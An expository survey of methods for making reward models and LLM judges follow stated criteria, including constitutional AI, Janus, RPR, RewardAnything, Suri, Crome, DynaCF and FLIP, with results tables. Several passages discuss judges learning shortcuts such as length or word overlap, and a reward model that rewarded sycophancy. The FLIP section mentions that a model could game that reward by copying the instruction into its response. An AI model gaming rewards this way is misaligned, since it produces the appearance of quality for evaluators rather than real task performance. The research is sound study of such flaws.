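In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own responses according to the developers' principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model also picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and developers train a reward model on these picks. Nobody can tailor the principle to the verdict, because the principle is chosen first. But the reward model receives only the prompt and a response, not the principle, so changing the principle after training can't change its scores.

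The labels can also depart from the principles behind them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with a visible weight for each behavior in a rubric, fitted to preferences that Google's Gemma gave under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. One remedy in the paper is to forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviors and negative weights for desirable ones.

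*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the criterion into the trained model's input. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo 66,000 existing instructions. For each one, it wrote three sets of user preferences, turned each set into a system prompt, and wrote a response to fit that prompt. For a programming question, the preferences might describe a user who knows the basics and wants to see several solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the model Janus.

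They tested Janus on 921 combinations of instructions and new preferences. Human evaluators rated its responses as good as or better than those of Mistral's own instruction-tuned version 75.2 percent of the time, and those of GPT-4 66.4 percent of the time. A further experiment varied the training data, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring the responses from 1 to 5:

| System prompt in training | Responses in training | Score on new preferences |
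|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Written to fit preferences | 4.01 |
| States the preferences | Written to fit preferences | 4.17 |

Almost half of the improvement came from the responses alone, without any stated preferences. Janus also scored only slightly lower when the researchers left the preferences out of the test. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from better responses in general. When the preferences for an instruction changed, Janus varied its wording more than GPT-4 Turbo, but variation alone doesn't show that each response suited its user.

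Lee and colleagues also built preference pairs in which the chosen response fits the stated preferences and the rejected one fits a different set. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both responses, so a model can't infer the label from the author's style. But the researchers showed each pair with only one set of preferences, so the rejected response never appears with the preferences it fits.

### Showing the same responses under opposite criteria

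Suppose every pair of responses appears twice, with opposite criteria and opposite labels. A judge that ignores the criterion gives the same verdict both times, so it scores exactly 50 percent. Favoring one response doesn't reduce its training loss either. If it gives response A probability p both times, its total loss on the two examples is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. The judge can improve on that accuracy or loss only by using the criterion.

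Reversing only some of the pairs helps less. In a set of 1,000 pairs, a default preference for long replies might match 800 labels. Adding reversed copies of 250 randomly chosen pairs gives the default 50 more right answers and 200 more wrong ones, so it gets 850 out of 1,250 right, or 68 percent. Its accuracy drops to 50 percent only when all 1,000 pairs have a reversed copy.

A judge that fails to learn the criteria may still be biased. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that when researchers randomly swapped half the labels in a preference dataset, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Random swaps differ from exact reversals, but a judge trained on reversed pairs might also rely on length if it fails to learn the criteria.

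The easiest way to reverse a criterion is to negate it, but this produces requests that few people would make, such as "The user wants an inaccurate answer." Also, if most reversed criteria contain "not" or ask for something bad, a judge can use that wording as a cue, picking the better response by default and the worse one whenever the cue appears.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces RPR, a dataset designed to make the verdict depend on the criterion. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, with each response better under a different criterion. Both criteria had to be ones that reasonable people might hold, and both responses had to be good. The instructions ruled out direct opposites, such as detail and brevity, and superficial criteria, such as "level of detail." A second round of prompting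 removed poor examples, leaving 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

For a prompt that asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favors nutritional facts and history, and the other favors the effect on the food industry. Another version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition. In samples of 100, people agreed with 97 percent of the labels for criteria and 95 percent for scenarios.

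Pitis and colleagues trained an existing Mistral reward model on RPR and some ordinary preference data. They also tested it on pairs made from the Janus test set, which was not in the training data:

| Model | RPR, no criterion | RPR, with criterion | Janus pairs, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| The same model after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 78.7% |
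| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 64.0% |

The first column confirms that the responses alone don't reveal the label. On Preference Bench, an older dataset with stated criteria, the judge Prometheus 2 scored 95.0 percent without the criterion and 95.1 percent with it, so a high score there is no evidence that a judge follows the criterion. The gain of almost 11 points on the Janus pairs is the most useful result because those preferences came from a different project.

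Reversed pairs penalize a judge for ignoring the criterion, but the judge can still choose the right essay by matching words. The economic criterion for the pizza essay shares the words "economic," "impact" and "industry" with the essay written to fit it, and the other essay repeats "nutritional" and "historical" from its own criterion, so a judge that only counted shared words would get both cases right.

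Criteria unlike the training data are a harder test. The researchers told the reward models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a model that fully followed this instruction would agree with the human choice well under 50 percent of the time. The original model agreed 64.8 percent of the time. The trained model agreed 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent when it had no criterion, so training helped but did not make the model reliable.

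The experiments also included criteria written backward. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the trained model matched 78.1 percent of human choices when GPT-4 wrote a criterion from the prompt and the two responses, and 90.9 percent when GPT-4 had also seen which response the person chose. Seeing the choice may have helped GPT-4 infer what the person wanted, or the criterion's wording may simply have revealed the winner.

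A test on new pairs can tell these explanations apart. GPT-4 Turbo simulated five users with different profiles, labeled pairs as each of them would, and then tried to infer each profile from a few of the choices. The trained model used the inferred profile to predict the user's other choices:

| Profile given to the model | Accuracy on other choices |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
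| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

The inferred profiles therefore contained real information about the choices, but the same model had simulated the users and inferred their profiles.

Some judges receive a user's past choices instead of a written criterion. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reversal test for these judges that swaps the winner and loser in some of the past choices and leaves the pair being judged unchanged. The test uses only swaps that should reverse the verdict under the dataset's own rules, and training data needs the same check.

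### Training on many written principles

Yu and colleagues trained the reward model RewardAnything on many different principles rather than on reversed pairs. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

For each benchmark prompt and principle, ten models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four other language models scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which enough of these four models, such as three, supported every comparison. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. The training data came from a similar process without the human check.

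The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for rankings and scores close to the consensus:

| Model | Accuracy on the 50 new principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything did well on principles it hadn't seen, though they came from the same pool as the training principles. The version without principles scored 67.4 percent. It would have scored 50 percent on perfectly reversed pairs, so general quality must predict many of the rankings. The models wrote new responses for each principle, so the benchmark never includes the same responses under opposite principles.

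In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested RewardAnything on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs with human labels for seven principles, such as clarity and the absence of repetition. RewardAnything scored 73.5 percent, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model that never saw the principle scored 89.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to RewardAnything, which got credit only if it picked the right response in both orders. But a model can do well on this benchmark by preferring good answers in general, because nearly everyone wants a clear answer without repetition. The researchers also corrected RewardAnything's score on RM-Bench from 86.4 to 83.1, because the original calculation used a different kind of average.

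### Keeping the response and corrupting the instruction

Reversed criteria change which of two responses should win. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) uses only one response and changes the instruction so that the response no longer fits. The data starts with 20,000 human-written passages from novels, fan fiction and web pages, most of them several thousand words long. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction for each passage, with a main goal and about ten constraints, then slightly edited the constraints so that the passage violated them.

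Let y be the passage, x the original instruction and x′ the corrupted one. The odds of an event with probability P are P / (1 − P). Training adds this term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

−log σ( log [odds(y | x) / odds(y | x′)] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the model assigns the passage the same probability after both instructions, the ratio is 1 and the term is about 0.69. If the odds are nine times higher after the true instruction, the term falls to about 0.11. Making the passage more likely by the same factor after both instructions leaves the term unchanged, so the model can lower it only by responding to the difference between the instructions.

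After this training, the model gave the passage a higher probability under the true instruction in 98.4 percent of test cases with a single constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset reached 81.2 percent, and the original Mistral model scored 62.5 percent. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the contrastive training used one constraint per instruction and the ordinary training used a varying number.

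The contrastive model's ability to recognize a mismatch between a constraint and a finished text barely helped it meet constraints in its own writing. Annotators read 30 texts from each model and found that the contrastive model fully satisfied 68 percent of the constraints, compared with 67 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. They did prefer the contrastive model's texts for their coherence and for the way they worked the constraints in.

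All of these tests used instructions from the same process as the training data. A corrupted instruction may also sound less natural than the original, so the model could learn to assign low probability to any passage that follows an odd request. Pham and colleagues note that they have yet to study surface features such as instruction length and shared wording. Pairing each corrupted instruction with a text that satisfies it would stop unnatural wording from signaling a mismatch, because original and corrupted instructions would each appear with both matching and mismatched texts.

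### Changing one relevant attribute at a time

In ordinary preference pairs, the winner often differs from the loser in accuracy, length, tone and formatting all at once. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that tries to separate the relevant differences from the others:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
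2. It rewrites a response to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair.
3. Two responses to one question also appear under an unrelated question, labeled as a tie. Two answers about leaves are equally useless to someone asking about tax, however long or well formatted they are.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and train on these along with the original data.

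For a tie, the loss is −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the two scores closer together. The selection in step 4 is nearly the opposite of a consistency filter.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to make reward models more robust.

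| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, the Qwen model scored 61.7 percent with Crome and 64.8 percent with RRM. Crome was also more robust when responses were changed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant comments to code. With the larger Gemma model, it did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change, none of which had appeared in that form in training. Leaving out the tied pairs made the reward model less robust.

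However, Crome's reward model doesn't receive a criterion, so these results concern a fixed idea of quality. The tied pairs train it to value a response according to the question. The same design might train a judge to ignore a criterion that is irrelevant to both responses, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test that.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the labels alone and changes how much each pair counts. Simple rules strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the winning response. If the reward model's preference then shrinks or reverses, the pair gets less weight, down to a minimum of a tenth. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a plain correct answer competes with a polished wrong one, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 41.3 to 50.0 percent and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8 to 54.4. Guessing would score 50, so the smaller model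 only rose from below chance to chance. Giving a pair less weight limits what the model learns from a cue but doesn't teach it what to use instead.

The timing of the check also mattered. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's score on the hard pairs to 38.5. At that point, the model had not yet developed the habits the check was supposed to find.

### Inferring the instruction from the response

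Developers can also use backward generation to check whether a response fits its instruction. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FLIP. A language model receives only the response and infers the instruction behind it. The score is the word overlap between the inferred and real instructions. If the real instruction includes both a system prompt and a user's request, the model also receives the request and infers the system prompt, so the method can also apply to a criterion stated in the system prompt.

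The researchers tested FLIP with 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses and guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares FLIP with the most accurate of three ways of asking the same models to judge directly.

| Type of question | Best direct judging | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3 | 59.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Precise instructions | 18.0 | 23.3 |
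| Math | 21.2 | 27.2 |
| Average | 21.0 | 34.5 |

FLIP clearly succeeds only at detecting answers that stray from the topic. Its other scores are close to chance, and the average improvement looks more impressive than it is because the direct judges scored below chance. With GPT-4.1, FLIP's advantage at detecting off-topic answers shrank to 1.6 points (75.0 against 73.4 percent). The researchers left out safety questions because a good refusal doesn't look like an answer to the request.

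The way FLIP measures overlap helps explain its weakness with precise instructions. It uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two instructions. Suppose the real instruction is "Explain briefly why leaves change color." The guess "Explain in detail why leaves change color" reverses the constraint but shares five words with the real instruction, so it scores 10/13, or 0.77. "Give a short explanation of why leaves change color" has the right meaning but scores only 8/15, or 0.53, because it shares four words.

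FLIP gave modest gains as a reward for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the reward through FLIP, and to 63.5 when the same small model graded responses directly. FLIP needs no reward training, so there are no training criteria to compare the test with. A model could still game it by copying the instruction into its response. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a bad response, FLIP lost accuracy but still beat direct judging.

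FLIP is less suitable for checking instruction backtranslation, since a second model with similar tendencies may make the same guess as the first. A low score could still be useful. For example, if the second model were given the page about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra and guessed a question about Bernard Haitink's award, the mismatch would reveal a paragraph that the generated question didn't cover.

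### Who decides what is relevant?

Several of these methods rely on a language model to decide what matters, which response fits, or both:

| Method | Source of the criteria | Who or what decides which response fits |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Developers | A language model |
| Janus | GPT-4 Turbo, guided by human examples | GPT-4 Turbo writes a response to fit |
| RPR | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, with small human checks |
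| RewardAnything | Researchers | Four language models, with human checks of the test set only |
| Suri | GPT-4 Turbo, from a human text | GPT-4 Turbo, with small human checks |
| Crome | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original preference labels, plus Gemini's rewrites |
| DynaCF | No stated criteria; rules define surface features | Original preference labels |
| FLIP | The existing instruction | Word overlap with a model's guess |

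This dependence can hide mistakes. If GPT-4 Turbo associates a formal tone with long words, it will write formal responses with long words, and a judge trained on them will learn the same association. The judge would then score well on formality in a test set from GPT-4 Turbo, despite the mistake. In Crome, if the model listed thoroughness as a relevant attribute, it could bring back the preference for length that the method is supposed to remove.

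Wang and colleagues, who built PrincipleBench, reduce this dependence by starting from the reasons people gave in written feedback on individual responses. DeepSeek V3 extracts principles from the feedback, notes whether the response satisfies each one, and quotes the supporting passage. The researchers keep a principle only if the other annotators of the same response raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three people agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9 percent of the time.

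The reward model trained on this data receives a principle and predicts whether a response satisfies it. It scored 76.3 percent on JudgeBench when given a principle suited to each type of question, and 70.9 percent when given "accuracy of information" for every question. The responses were the same in both tests, so at least some of its verdicts depended on the stated principle.
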